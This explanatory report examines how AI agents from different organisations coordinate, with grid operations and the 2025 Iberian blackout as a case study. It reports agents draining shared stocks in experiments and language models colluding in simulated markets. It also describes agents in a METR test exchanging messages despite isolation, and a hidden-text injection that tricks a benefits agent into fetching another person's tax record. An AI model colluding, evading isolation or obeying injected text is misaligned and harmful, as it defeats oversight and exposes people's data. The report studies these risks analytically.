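Suppose the grid company must cut demand by 30 megawatts on a cold evening, and the water company and the railway each have an AI agent that answers the grid company's requests. The water company could cut its use by 20 megawatts and the railway by 15. A single planner who knew both figures would quickly find the 30 megawatts, but two separate agents may not.

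One obstacle is that the agents' goals conflict. The water company judges its agent by water pressure, while the railway judges its agent by how many trains run on time. If both must cut back, each agent scores best when the other makes most of the cut. Making either agent concede more would make it worse at the job its owner bought it for.

The agents also have private information. Only the water company knows how full its reservoirs are, and only the railway knows which trains are nearly empty. If both agents expect the grid company to take whatever they admit they can spare, both have a reason to understate it. Suppose each offers 10 megawatts. The grid company counts 20 and cuts off a district to save the other 10 it needs, although the two companies could have spared 35.

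Even after agents reach an agreement, one of them may break it. The water company's agent might offer to fill the reservoirs in the afternoon, at some expense, if the railway runs fewer trains at six. Once the reservoirs are full, the railway's agent gains nothing more by keeping its side of the bargain, and a water company that foresees this will not fill them early. People handle this problem with contracts, penalties and reputations, but an AI agent's promise has an extra weakness because its owner can change its instructions or replace its model before the promise falls due.

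### A stock that doubles

Agencies often draw on something they share, such as groundwater or an energy reserve. In a simple version, five users share a stock of 100 units. In each round they take what they want, and whatever they leave then doubles, up to a limit of 100:

next stock = 2 × (stock − amount taken), but never more than 100

If each user takes 10, they leave 50, which doubles to 100, and they can repeat this indefinitely. If each tries to take 12, the stock runs out in the third round.

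| Round | Stock at the start | Taken | Left | After doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 60 | 40 | 80 |
| 2 | 80 | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| 3 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 0 |

By the end, each user has had 32 units. At 10 units a round, each would have had 120 after 12 rounds, and the stock would still be full.

One greedy user is enough to cause a collapse. If four users take 10 units each and one takes 12, the stock starts the first five rounds at 100, 96, 88, 72 and 40, so in the fifth round it cannot supply the 52 they want. The greedy user gets more than the others in each of the first four rounds, but by the
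 end of the fifth it has had at most 60 units, half of the 120 it would have got by taking 10 a round for 12 rounds.

The users could recover from one bad round. If the stock is 80 and they take 6 each, 50 is left, which doubles back to 100. If they go back to taking 10 each, 30 is left after the first round and 10 after the second, and then the stock runs out. The safe total is half the current stock, so agents that agreed on "10 each" would also have to notice when that was no longer safe.

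### GovSim: language models share a lake

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tested language models on this problem in a simulation called GovSim. Five agents, all running on the same model, shared a lake of fish, a pasture or an unpolluted river. The three scenarios were mathematically equivalent. Each month the agents privately chose how much to take, then saw what everyone had taken and could discuss it in ordinary language. If the stock fell below 5, it collapsed permanently. A run succeeded if the stock survived for 12 months.

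Each model played 15 runs, five in each setting. The most successful models were these:

| Model | Runs that survived 12 months | Average months survived | Average total per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 9.3 | 66.0 |
| Claude-3 Opus | 46.7% | 6.9 | 58.5 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 40.0% | 6.6 | 62.4 |
| Qwen-110B | 20.0% | 4.5 | 36.3 |
| GPT-4 | 6.7% | 3.9 | 31.5 |

None of the other models made the stock last a year, and most emptied it almost at once. The five copies of Llama-3-70B, for example, averaged 20 units each, so together they had taken all 100 in the first month. Fifteen runs are too few to rank the top three models, but the gap between them and the weakest is large.

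The agents seem to have failed largely because they did not work out how their choices would affect the stock. When the experimenters asked the models to choose an amount on their own, without a group, even the best chose a sustainable one at most 30% of the time. The more successful models overused the stock by 22% more when they could not talk to each other than when they could.

Piatti and colleagues also added a sentence to each agent's memory saying that the stock would shrink if everyone took more than a certain amount. The stock then survived four months longer on average. They describe this as a form of moral reasoning, in which the agent asks what would happen if everybody did the same. But the sentence also gave the agents the safe amount, which they otherwise had to calculate, so the experiment can't show whether the moral reasoning or the number helped. This may not matter much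 for a government, since a regulator could publish the safe amount each day.

Four GPT-4o agents settled into a pattern for three months before the experimenters added a fifth, with instructions to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. The survival rate fell from 53.3% to 33.3%. In one of the better runs, the newcomer took a large share at first, then cut back after the others objected.

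### Newer models and harder games

GovSim's models are now outdated. More capable models would presumably do the arithmetic correctly, but they still might not cooperate. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested some of the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Seven agents each received 20 tokens a round for 15 rounds and decided how many to put into a common pool. The experimenters multiplied the pool by 1.6 and divided it equally among its members.

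If all seven agents share one pool, a token put into it returns 1.6 tokens to the group but only

1.6 ÷ 7 ≈ 0.23

to the agent that gave it. An agent that thinks only of its own payoff in that round should give nothing, although the group does best if everyone gives everything.

Llama-3.3-70B, which is not a reasoning model, gave an average of 18.7 of its 20 tokens, close to the 18.3 that people gave in an earlier experiment. GPT-4o gave 13.7, and the reasoning model o1-mini gave 5.4. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that better reasoning does not necessarily lead to cooperation. Their results support this, but they do not show that more reasoning always reduces cooperation, since another reasoning model, o3-mini, gave 9.3 tokens at its lowest reasoning setting and 12.6 at its highest.

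Agents could also join a group whose members could spend tokens to reward or punish one another. A punishment that cost one token took three from its target. At its highest setting, o3-mini handed out nearly as many punishments as rewards. It earned about 37 tokens a round, less than the 40 each agent would have had if nobody had contributed or punished. The punishments probably cancelled out the gains from cooperation. An agency that lets its agents penalise other agencies' agents, say by delaying their requests, could have the same problem.

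The agents in this game could not communicate with each other, and the experimenters gave them new names every round, so none could build a reputation. A finance ministry and a health ministry, by contrast, have dealt with each other for decades.

*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) used more recent models and a problem closer to a national system. Four copies of GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite or Grok-4.3 acted as small electricity users with their own generation, so they had a surplus by day and a shortage at night. They could store energy privately, add to or draw from a shared reserve, or use less. Each had instructions to keep its own supply going. The reserve refilled fastest when it was about half full, just as the stock of 100 grows most when its users leave 50.

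All three models sustained the reserve as long as the group needed no more than it could replace. In the hardest condition, the group needed 20% more than the maximum the reserve could replace in a round, so at least one agent had to get less than it needed. The agents' early requests in that condition averaged 1.21 times this maximum. The reserve fell below its most productive level between the fifth and seventh rounds, and the same agents had less power later.

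The comparison with a calculated ideal is the most useful part of the experiment. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues worked out what users would do if each cared only about itself but gave next round's supply 95% of the weight of this round's. At that rate, supply ten rounds ahead still counts for

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

or 60% as much as supply now. Such users would have kept the reserve going. The models drained it as if they cared much less about later rounds, so selfishness alone does not explain the failure. Impatience may also be easier to correct. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) mentions an experiment by Willis and colleagues in which agents that explicitly considered future consequences sustained a shared pool better than short-sighted ones.

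However, the agents in the energy experiment could not communicate or see what the others had taken, and two of the three models were small, cheap versions. The result points to a risk with isolated agents that have narrow instructions, but it is weak evidence about what the strongest models of 2026 would do if they could communicate.

There is less evidence on bargaining. In GovSim, about half of what the agents said to one another was negotiation, and most conversations ended with a limit at or below the safe amount. An agent that had caught more than the others usually avoided the subject. But all five agents had equal standing, which ministries rarely have. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* points out that no agent in earlier experiments had the formal right to take everything left in a shared pool. A finance ministry that can take back unspent budgets has a similar right, and other ministries'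 agents might spend early to avoid losing the money.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond and colleagues, 2025) divides the failures of interacting agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion, a useful distinction because the three have different remedies.

Miscoordination occurs when agents have compatible goals but their actions do not fit together. For example, the agents of two ambulance services might each send their nearest crew to the same crash and leave the next town uncovered. Neither service gains from the mistake, and one message or a fixed rule would prevent it. Hammond and colleagues include a case study of driving, where agents that have never dealt with each other must coordinate on the spot. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which capable models failed to avoid such mistakes even when they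 had nothing to lose by avoiding them.

When agents have conflicting goals, as a water company and a railway do, more messages may not help, because each agent can use them to bluff. Somebody has to set priorities or penalize broken promises, which is as much a political task as a technical one. For example, no protocol can determine whether trains or water pumps matter more when they compete for power.

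In collusion, agents cooperate at someone else's expense. Suppose three builders' AI agents bid for government contracts that would each cost €9 million to carry out. If they compete, the winner bids €10 million and makes €1 million. If they take turns winning with a bid of €12 million while the other two bid higher, each winner makes €3 million and the state overpays by €2 million a contract. The agents can collude this way without exchanging messages, as long as each learns that low bids lead to low bids from the others. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues cite experiments from 2024 in which language models in simulated markets reached collusive outcomes or divided up the market without being told to.

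AI agents can collude on things other than prices. In August 2026 METR reported that agents had exchanged messages and acted together during a test that was meant to keep them isolated from one another. In a government, an agent that checks payments might come to approve almost everything another agent drafts, because both score well when cases move quickly.

A government can't expect to reduce all three problems just by training its agents to cooperate better. An agent that is good at finding arrangements that suit every participant will find them for builders raising a price as well as for ministries saving a reserve.

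### When every agency makes the same mistake

Agencies can also fail together without interacting at all. Suppose five agencies each use an AI that gets one decision in 20 wrong. If the five models make their mistakes independently, the chance that all five are wrong at once is

0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0000003

or about one in 3.2 million. If all five agencies use one model and give it the same data, the chance could be as high as one in 20. This is correlated error.

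The shared model makes no more mistakes on average than the independent models, but its mistakes happen together, so 95% of occasions have no mistake anywhere, compared with about 77% for the independent models. This may be acceptable for routine permits, since an error in one person's permit doesn't affect other applicants. It is much worse in an emergency, because a hospital with a failing generator can borrow one from the army only if the army's planning has not failed in the same way.

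Real systems fall somewhere in between, but even a few shared errors make it much more likely that all the models fail together. Suppose the five models are different and each is still wrong one time in 20, but in one decision in 100 they all make the same mistake, for example because they learned from the same outdated map. All five are then wrong about one time in 100, tens of thousands of times as often as if their errors were independent. Buying from five suppliers therefore gives limited protection if the suppliers build on the same underlying model or train on the same material.

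A shared model also weakens the checks agents make on each other. If the audit office's agent runs on the same model as the benefits office's agent, it may approve a wrong decision for the same reason the benefits office's agent made it.

On the other hand, two copies of one model are more likely than two different models to interpret a message the same way. A country's agencies would probably use a mixture of models, but GovSim and the energy experiment both used groups of identical agents, so neither can show whether a mixture would cooperate better or worse.

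### How agents find tools and one another

Agents need a way to exchange messages before they can use them to cooperate or collude. Two open protocols, which are agreed rules for the format and order of messages, now handle much of this exchange.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic published in November 2024, connects an AI application to tools and data. For example, a benefits office's agent may need a person's income. The office's software connects to an MCP server, a program that the tax board might run. The server returns a list of its tools, each with a name, a description in ordinary language and the inputs it requires. The agent's model uses the descriptions to choose the income tool. The office's software then sends the request, and the server returns the person's income.

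A common protocol mainly saves labour. Connecting 20 agents to 30 databases could take 600 separate connectors (20 × 30) without one, but takes only 50 with one, because each agent and each database needs a single connector. Tool descriptions can also help the model catch differences in what data means. If a task requires last month's income after tax, a tool described as "yearly income before tax" gives the model a chance to detect the mismatch, provided the description is accurate.

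Google introduced Agent2Agent (A2A) in April 2025 to let AI agents communicate with each other. An agent publishes an "agent card", a short file that lists what it can do, where to reach it and how to sign in. The water company's agent could read the grid company's card and send it a task, such as finding a cheaper hour for pumping. Unlike a tool, which normally does what the caller requests, the grid company's agent may have goals of its own. It could accept the task, refuse it, ask for more information or report progress, without revealing how it reached its answer.

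### Identity, permission and liability

Like a business card, an agent card does not prove what it states. Both protocols can work with sign-in standards such as OAuth, which lets a person give a program limited access to an account without sharing a password. Each organisation must still decide whom to trust and what to allow. Estonia's X-Road partly addresses this by admitting only known organisations, and the UAE's FedAI gateway is meant to list approved suppliers.

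The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes mostly voluntary technical standards, has studied how early users of AI agents handle identity. @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*, an account of NIST's August 2026 post, describes people lending agents their own login details. If an official did this and the agent looked up 5,000 people overnight, the tax board's records would list the searches under her name, and nobody could easily prove whether she or the agent made them. Passwords and keys that stay valid for months add to the danger, because a thief who finds one in a log file can use it until it stops working.

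Agents can cause trouble with permissions that were harmless when people held them. An official may have the right to delete files in four systems and rarely use it, while an agent with the same right could delete the files in all four in a minute. An agent therefore needs narrower permissions than the person it works for.

If a person must approve every step an agent takes, there can be too many requests to review carefully. An official with 400 requests in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, even with no other work. According to @IT, NIST warns that people who receive too many requests start approving them by reflex. One alternative it describes is a "flight plan" that a person approves in advance. The water company might let its agent move pumping by up to three hours as long as the reservoirs stay above 60%, and the system would stop the agent if it tried anything else.

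An outsider can also trick an agent into misusing permissions it properly holds, which security specialists call a "confused deputy" attack. For example, an applicant might attach a document with hidden text that tells the benefits agent to fetch a neighbour's tax record. The tax board would receive a correctly signed request from an office it trusts. To prevent the misuse, the tax board needs to know which case the request belongs to as well as which office sent it.

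Neither protocol can determine who pays when something goes wrong. Suppose the water company's agent, built by one firm on another firm's model, relies on a wrong forecast from the grid company's agent and lets a town's reservoir run dry. The messages may show what each agent sent, but liability depends on contracts and law. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, participants in a NIST workshop wanted responsibilities to be clear across vendors and other partners, and warned that agents may fail faster than human responders can react.

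### NIST's work on agent standards

In January 2026, NIST published its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (2026), by Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, reports wide agreement among respondents that agents bring new security threats and that worry about these threats holds back adoption. Respondents thought established security practices remained relevant but needed adapting.

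In February NIST launched an initiative to help industry develop agent standards, support open protocols and advance research on agents' security and identity. *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* gives two reasons for it: security, and the concern that agents that can't work together would fragment the market and slow adoption. The initiative largely leaves writing the protocols to industry and open-source developers.

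NIST's most concrete work concerns identity. A concept paper, also from February, proposed giving agents their own identities instead of letting them run anonymously under shared logins. Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents* reports that NIST asked whether an agent should keep one permanent identity or receive a new one for each task. For a government, a permanent identity makes it easier to trace an agent's record over the years, while a temporary one is less useful if stolen. The project would build on standards that many organisations already use, including OAuth, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Seeks Input on AI Agent Identity Standards*.

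*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth and colleagues, 2026), published on 27 October after more than 600 responses, sets out ten principles. Biometric Update summarises them in *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. Every agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and access that is minimal, temporary and easy to withdraw. People should step in when the stakes rise. The system that decides what an agent may do should be separate from the agent's reasoning, and the agent should be unable to alter the record of its actions.

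These principles would help with the lent login and the hidden text in the applicant's document. They would do little to protect the shared stock, because five agents with valid identities and minimal permissions could still take 12 units each. NIST's principles are meant to keep agents within their authority, but agents can drain a reserve without exceeding that authority.

In October, NIST also published ten voluntary practices with CISA and the National Security Agency for responding when AI agents act without instruction and undermine their operators' controls. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, they cover training and evaluation by AI developers, so they do not yet offer guidance to a benefits office whose own agent misbehaves. NIST plans to add AI to its general guidance on security incidents and may include a section on malfunctions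 and other unintended actions.

NIST acknowledges that existing standards and technology do not fully meet all ten identity principles. It plans to run demonstrations with commercially available products and then publish a practice guide with worked examples. Until then, agencies that want to connect their agents to another agency's have to work out many of the details themselves.

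## Electricity grids: what software already controls and what operators decide

If a grid company connected an AI agent to other organisations' agents, it would join a system in which software already makes most of the fast decisions. Devices on the grid disconnect lines and change power stations' output without anyone's approval, and have done so for decades because people react too slowly. Most of them follow fixed rules and don't use AI. Unlike most AI in government offices, they have the authority to act, but each controls very little.

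### Control from milliseconds to days

When a tree falls on a power line, a protective relay detects the abnormal current and triggers a circuit breaker to disconnect the line, usually within about a tenth of a second. The relay is set to protect that one line, regardless of whether the rest of the grid can operate without it.

Over the next few seconds, supply and demand have to stay equal. European grids run at 50 hertz, or 50 cycles a second, and if demand exceeds supply the generators slow down slightly and the frequency falls. Controllers at the power stations respond within seconds by raising output. Central software then restores the balance by correcting each area's area control error:

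area control error = (actual exports − scheduled exports) + B × (actual frequency − scheduled frequency)

B is the number of megawatts (MW) by which the area should respond to a change of one hertz. Suppose B is 1,000, and an area that should export 500 MW is exporting only 440 while the frequency is 49.98 hertz. Its error is

(440 − 500) + 1,000 × (49.98 − 50) = −60 − 20 = −80 MW

so the area is 80 MW short, and the software raises its power stations' output by about that much.

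The second half of the formula stops one area from undoing its help to another. Suppose a neighbour loses a power station and the frequency again falls to 49.98 Hz. The first area's generators automatically produce 20 MW more, which flows across the border and raises its exports from 500 MW to 520 MW. The error is 20 − 20 = 0, so the software does not reduce the extra output. If the formula included only exports, the software would cut them back when the neighbour needed them. Countries coordinate this way by using one agreed formula, without bargaining.

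Economic dispatch, which software repeats every few minutes in some markets, works out how much each power station should produce. Suppose a city needs 350 MW. Plant A, far away, can produce 400 MW at €30 per megawatt-hour, and plant B, next to the city, charges €70. The cheapest solution is to use only plant A, at a cost of

350 × €30 = €10,500 an hour

Now suppose that the line from plant A can carry only 250 MW. If a and b are the two plants' outputs, the software has to minimise

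30a + 70b, where a + b = 350 and a ≤ 250

The best it can do is 250 MW from A and 100 MW from B:

250 × €30 + 100 × €70 = €14,500 an hour

The line limit therefore costs €4,000 an hour, and each extra megawatt of capacity would save €40 of that. Operators usually keep lines below their physical maximum because the grid must keep working after the sudden loss of any one line or power station.

People start planning days ahead, using simulations to decide which power lines can be switched off for repairs and which power stations must run even if cheaper ones are available.

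| Layer | Typical time | Who or what acts |
|---|---|---|
| Protective relays | Fractions of a second | Devices, without approval |
| Frequency control | Seconds to minutes | Software, within reserves that people arranged beforehand |
| Economic dispatch | Minutes to an hour | Software calculates, and operators can intervene |
| Switching lines and voltage equipment | Minutes, or seconds if automatic | Operators in some countries, local controllers in others |
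| Planning | Hours to days | People, with simulations |

### Where operators use machine learning

Machine learning, in which software finds patterns in data instead of following written rules, is used on the grid mostly for forecasting and maintenance. It predicts tomorrow's demand or solar output, identifies transformers likely to fail, and detects faults in streams of measurements. The Federation of American Scientists' *Unlocking AI's Grid Modernization Potential* scored 14 uses for readiness and impact, and detecting abnormal events ranked highest on both. Operations tools averaged 3.6 out of 5 for readiness, compared with 2.3 for planning tools. The scores are one author's judgement, on a scale refined with a language model, so small differences between them mean little.

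*AI for the Grid*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, cites an International Energy Agency survey in which 70% of grid operators reported using AI to manage and plan equipment, but only 23% reported using it for daily operations such as forecasting demand. Operators preferred software that advises them and were sceptical of relying on AI for critical decisions. The tools they use most are therefore not the ones that an expert considers readiest, perhaps because there is time to correct a bad maintenance plan.

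An AI's forecasts can change how the grid runs even if the AI controls no switches. CSIS describes AI tools that use local weather to estimate how much power a line can carry, which increases when wind cools the line. If a breeze let the line from plant A carry 270 MW instead of 250, the dispatch software would use the extra capacity and save €800 an hour. If the forecast overestimated the breeze, the software would overload the line.

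Researchers have also tried to give AI more of the operator's job. In 2019 RTE, France's grid operator, began a series of competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network, in which AI agents ran a simulated grid, largely by rearranging the connections at substations so that no line stayed overloaded. By 2020 the agents had to cope with an opponent that disconnected lines, and in 2021 the organisers let them warn a human operator when they expected to fail. The agents found useful switching plans, but the simulation moved in five-minute steps, so a voltage collapse lasting seconds would have begun and ended within one step.

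Later work has mostly been on AI that assists operators. RTE and the Dutch-German operator TenneT joined AI4REALNET, an EU research project on AI that supports the people who run power grids, railways and air traffic. In 2025 California's grid operator prepared to test Genie, a generative AI tool for going through reports of equipment outages, which its staff had searched by hand. No operator of a national transmission grid is known to let a learning system switch high-voltage lines by itself, and no known published results from a control room compare operators' decisions with and without an AI adviser.

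### The blackout of 28 April 2025

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all electricity. The blackout affected nearly 60 million people, and restoring power to all of them took about 17 hours, according to UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026). A panel of 49 experts investigated it for ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission system operators, which run the high-voltage grids. They did not identify AI as a cause, and ENTSO-E's chair said nothing pointed to a cyberattack, according to The Sun Malaysia's *Iberian blackout first known caused by excessive voltage, report says*.

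The problem was excessive voltage. Operators control voltage with reactive power, which moves back and forth between equipment and the grid without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage nearby, and equipment that produces it raises the voltage. A long, lightly loaded line produces reactive power, so voltage tends to rise when demand is low.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
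| 10:30 | First significant voltage swings in Spain |
| 12:03 to 12:08 | First oscillation, mainly in Spain and Portugal |
| 12:19 to 12:22 | Second oscillation, across the continent |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, with 355 MW of generation |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW lost in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 MW lost across five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
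| 12:33:21 | The ordinary (alternating-current) lines to France and Morocco disconnect |

In an oscillation, generators in different regions swing against one another and power surges back and forth between them. Spanish and French operators calmed both oscillations by switching on more lines, cutting Spain's exports and changing how a direct-current link to France worked. ENTSO-E's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025) explains that these measures also raised the voltage, because each line now carried less power.

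The operators could also use shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power. But the voltage had dipped during the oscillations, and they had disconnected some reactors to keep it up. By 12:32 about 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected, according to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026). Staff had to switch the rest by hand and didn't have time to do so.

Many solar and wind plants worsened the rise in voltage by following their rules, which required them to absorb reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. A plant producing 100 MW might absorb 20 units of reactive power. If it cut its output to 50 MW, it would absorb only 10, which pushed the voltage up. Once protective devices began disconnecting plants, each disconnection removed more absorption and raised the voltage at the remaining plants.

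Spain's emergency scheme was designed for a shortage of power, but this emergency involved an overvoltage. The software had full authority to act, and when the frequency fell, it quickly and automatically disconnected customers. That helps in a shortage, but customers' demand also holds the voltage down. *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), by the American research institute EPRI, points out that disconnecting customers can make an overvoltage worse.

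ENTSO-E found several causes. Spain allowed voltage on its 400-kilovolt grid to reach 435 kilovolts, while Portugal's limit was 420. Spain's higher limit left little margin before equipment disconnected. Some conventional power stations absorbed less reactive power than the rules required and faced no financial penalty. Some protective devices had settings that did not match the rules or the grid's needs.

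The panel did not assign legal blame, and the companies still dispute who was at fault. In a press release, Red Eléctrica (2026), Spain's grid operator, denied that it had failed and pointed to the generators. The EPRI review raises more questions about the control room, but Iberdrola and Endesa, which own power stations, paid for it, and it predates the panel's final report. Its questions are still useful for judging what an AI adviser could have done.

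### What an adviser could have changed

The separation from France came 24 seconds after the first major disconnection. A person needs most of that time to notice and understand an alarm, so even the best advice would have come too late. Automatic equipment might have helped. EPRI reports that about half of France's comparable voltage equipment switches automatically. In Sweden in 2022, 35 such devices switched in quick succession after a long fault and helped prevent a collapse. These schemes use local controllers with fixed rules, so the most useful automation in those 24 seconds would probably not have been AI.

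An adviser would have had a better chance in the 11 minutes after the second oscillation ended, when it could have recommended reconnecting the reactors before the voltage rose. The grid looked fairly calm to a person at that point. A minute before the blackout, the voltage was below 420 kilovolts and no notable oscillation was visible, according to T&D World's *The Iberian Outage*. When the Granada transformer disconnected, the voltage on its transmission side was 417.9 kilovolts, well within the official Spanish limit. An adviser that checked only that limit would have raised no alarm. To detect the danger, it would have needed the settings of protective devices that belonged to other companies.

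An AI would also have needed to know how much reactive power the generators were absorbing and how much they should have been absorbing. Operators could not monitor the difference in real time, pv magazine reported. Displaying it would have been useful even without an AI.

An AI might have helped most by assessing the grid faster. Control rooms commonly use simulations that check every five to fifteen minutes whether the grid could survive another failure. That morning the operators carried out more than 100 manual switching actions. In one ten-minute period they disconnected 17 reactors, connected five lines and changed the settings of the direct-current link twice, a total of 24 actions. A simulation that ran every five minutes would have missed the effect of about 12 actions between runs. A machine-learning model that estimated the simulation's results within a second could have kept up,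 if it was accurate in such unusual conditions. Nobody has published which tools the Spanish control room had or what they showed.

A good adviser might also have reduced the need for the voltage-raising measures. heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula* reports that the first oscillation was set off by a faulty control in an inverter, the device that connects a solar plant or battery to the grid. EPRI later ran measurements from 74 points through a tool that estimates where an oscillation comes from, and traced it to the area around Mérida, in the south-west. If operators had known at 12:04 which plant to disconnect, they might have left more of the grid alone. But the tool gave only a rough area, and EPRI warns against concluding that such tools would have prevented the blackout. The second oscillation also followed a pattern common to the whole continental grid, so it might have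 happened anyway.

Operators had the most time and the most options in the morning. Spain has about 20 gigawatts of hydroelectric capacity, and many large hydro units had been running that morning before shutting down in response to market prices. These units can restart quickly and help control voltage, but EPRI found no explanation of why operators did not bring them back after the first swings at 10:30. The public reports do discuss gas plants, but those started too slowly to help at once.

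Recordings supplied by Endesa suggest that the operators already knew part of what an adviser would have told them. They discussed a shortage of voltage-controlling generators in the south and said they could not get more partly because of the market's merit order, which calls on the cheapest plants first. The recordings do not show whether they thought they were allowed to override that order. As in the Robodebt affair, people recognised a problem but lacked, or believed they lacked, the power to fix it. An AI's recommendation could have helped them justify an expensive decision, but a standing rule that safety comes before price would have done so more reliably.

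The evening before, a power station in Andalusia reported that it would be unavailable. Red Eléctrica replaced it for the night, then checked the grid's security and decided it did not need a replacement for the daytime. Spain began the day with the fewest large voltage-controlling generators of the year so far. A planning adviser could easily have flagged that number. It is less clear whether anyone would have paid to run another plant, since the human planners had considered the same question and decided against it.

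Spain has relied mainly on equipment and incentives as a remedy. According to pv magazine's *An uncomfortable truth* (2026), plants totalling 14.5 gigawatts, including 6 gigawatts of renewables, could adjust voltage to the operator's targets by May 2026. New rules pay plants for following those targets in real time. An AI coordinating this grid would have more plants through which to control voltage than it would have had in April 2025.

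### Why wider authority is difficult

The Iberian blackout was the first of its kind in Europe, so no AI could have learned from an earlier one. Ten years of Spanish data in five-minute intervals would contain about a million intervals and one disaster, so a model trained on it could be right about 99.9999% of the time by always recommending normal operation. Because many hours of high voltage ended harmlessly, the model would also have learned that high voltage is harmless. EPRI suspects that people can learn the same lesson, and calls this the normalisation of deviance.

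Simulated disasters can fill part of the gap, but only if the simulation resembles the grid. Before Brazil's 2023 blackout, inaccurate models of wind and solar plants kept the operator from seeing the risk, and about 30 million people lost power after a single line failed. After a nationwide blackout in Sri Lanka in February 2025, the grid's owner went door to door collecting records from thousands of solar inverters to find out how they had behaved. Spain had too few high-speed measuring devices to reconstruct the last oscillations fully, according to Digital Substation. An AI trained on that reconstruction would lack the same data.

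Even a perfect adviser can recommend only what the grid's equipment can do. A reactor is either on or off, and operators switched one in the south six times in three hours, which is hard on the equipment. Red Eléctrica (2025) argued that its reactors worked properly but could not replace generators that adjust continuously. An AI that fully understood the grid at 12:33 would still have had only switches that took too long to operate.

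A grid's data and the authority to control it are split among many owners. The transmission operator runs the high-voltage lines, other companies own the power stations and local networks, and households own many of the solar panels. The official investigators had serious difficulty getting good data from several Spanish distributors and generating companies, even with a legal mandate and months to collect it. An AI that needed the same data every few seconds would depend on permissions and connections that did not exist. Plants with different owners can also fail in the same way if they share the same settings, and Power Magazine reports that some plants seem to have used their manufacturers' defaults.

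Someone also has to certify the AI. Engineers can test a relay on a bench because they know in advance which currents should trip it. CSIS notes that operators cannot easily verify the output of a system they treat as a black box, and it recommends trials in simulated copies of the grid first. It is already unclear how companies can validate and audit AI planning tools, which are less urgent than control-room tools, and the Federation of American Scientists wants American regulators to clarify this. Legal duties for such systems differ between countries. A grid company that can't show a regulator why its AI switched a line will probably keep the AI in an advisory role.

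### Does an override keep people in control?

Thapa and colleagues argue that people with formal authority over an AI may not have effective control of it during an incident, because operators may trust it too much to intervene or it may act faster than they can.

Their evidence on this point is 40 sources that they read and classified, so it reflects what researchers worry about, not how often overrides fail. The Iberian blackout is a real case comparable to their invented control-room failure, although no AI was involved. The operators had every formal right to act. If one of them had taken 10 seconds to notice the alarm, 20 to understand it, 15 to choose a reactor and 10 to switch it, the response would have taken 55 seconds. That is a generous guess, and the separation from France came after 24 seconds, so the right to intervene was useless in the last part of the sequence.

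That supports Thapa and colleagues' conclusion but not quite their account of it, which treats the gap between machine speed and human oversight as a qualitatively new challenge. The gap is very old on the grid, where no operator has ever been able to override a relay in time. People accepted this because they could write the relay's rule themselves and test it beforehand. The real difference is that a learning system that switched reactors just as fast would be harder to check in advance.

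More automatic action can sometimes leave people with more control. If reactors had switched automatically within limits the operators had chosen, the grid might have stayed in a state that operators could still influence. People can control decisions that take seconds by setting limits in advance, since requiring their approval for each action would only slow the response. An override can work for decisions that take minutes, such as starting a hydro plant, if the operator has the information and knows another plan.

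Thapa and colleagues sensibly suggest that operators measure the time from the start of a problem until a person or system contains it, as well as how accurately an AI detects it. That time should include how long people spend interpreting alerts and getting approval. A drill could measure it with the AI working normally, giving bad advice, and switched off. The blackout provides no evidence about automation bias, because there was no AI for people to trust.

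The drill with the AI switched off would also show whether the operators had lost their skills. EPRI describes how experienced operators notice small signs, such as an odd response after a routine switching action, and act on instinct in an emergency. They learned to do this over years of handling the grid themselves. If an AI took over the routine voltage work, new operators would see far fewer of the grid's responses but would still have to take over in an emergency. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as an irony of automation.

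No known study has measured whether grid operators lose skill after using AI. The nearest recent evidence comes from medicine. Before four Polish clinics introduced AI, their doctors found precancerous growths in about 28% of colonoscopies. Afterwards, they found them in about 22% of the colonoscopies they did without AI. The study was observational, so something else at the clinics may have caused the drop, and looking for growths is different from running a grid. Still, the study suggests that skills can fade within months.

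Even if operators keep their old skills, those may not be enough, because grids full of inverters behave differently from the ones senior operators trained on. EPRI warns that these grids can fail with fewer early signs, and many training simulators cannot reproduce how these grids behave. North American operators have to pass regular tests against a common standard, but Europe has no such requirement, and some of its grid companies train people only on the job. Without test results from before they adopted an AI, those companies would find it hard to tell whether their operators had become worse at working without it.

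## Arguments that advice and dependence could cost people control

Several researchers argue that a whole government could lose control by relying on AI, much as a grid operator gets out of practice when an AI does the routine work. They argue that the government would find it much harder to recover than the operator, whose employer can retrain her. No country has gone through this, so the best available test is whether the researchers' premises hold in smaller cases, such as Australia's benefits office and Spain's grid.

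### Gradual disempowerment

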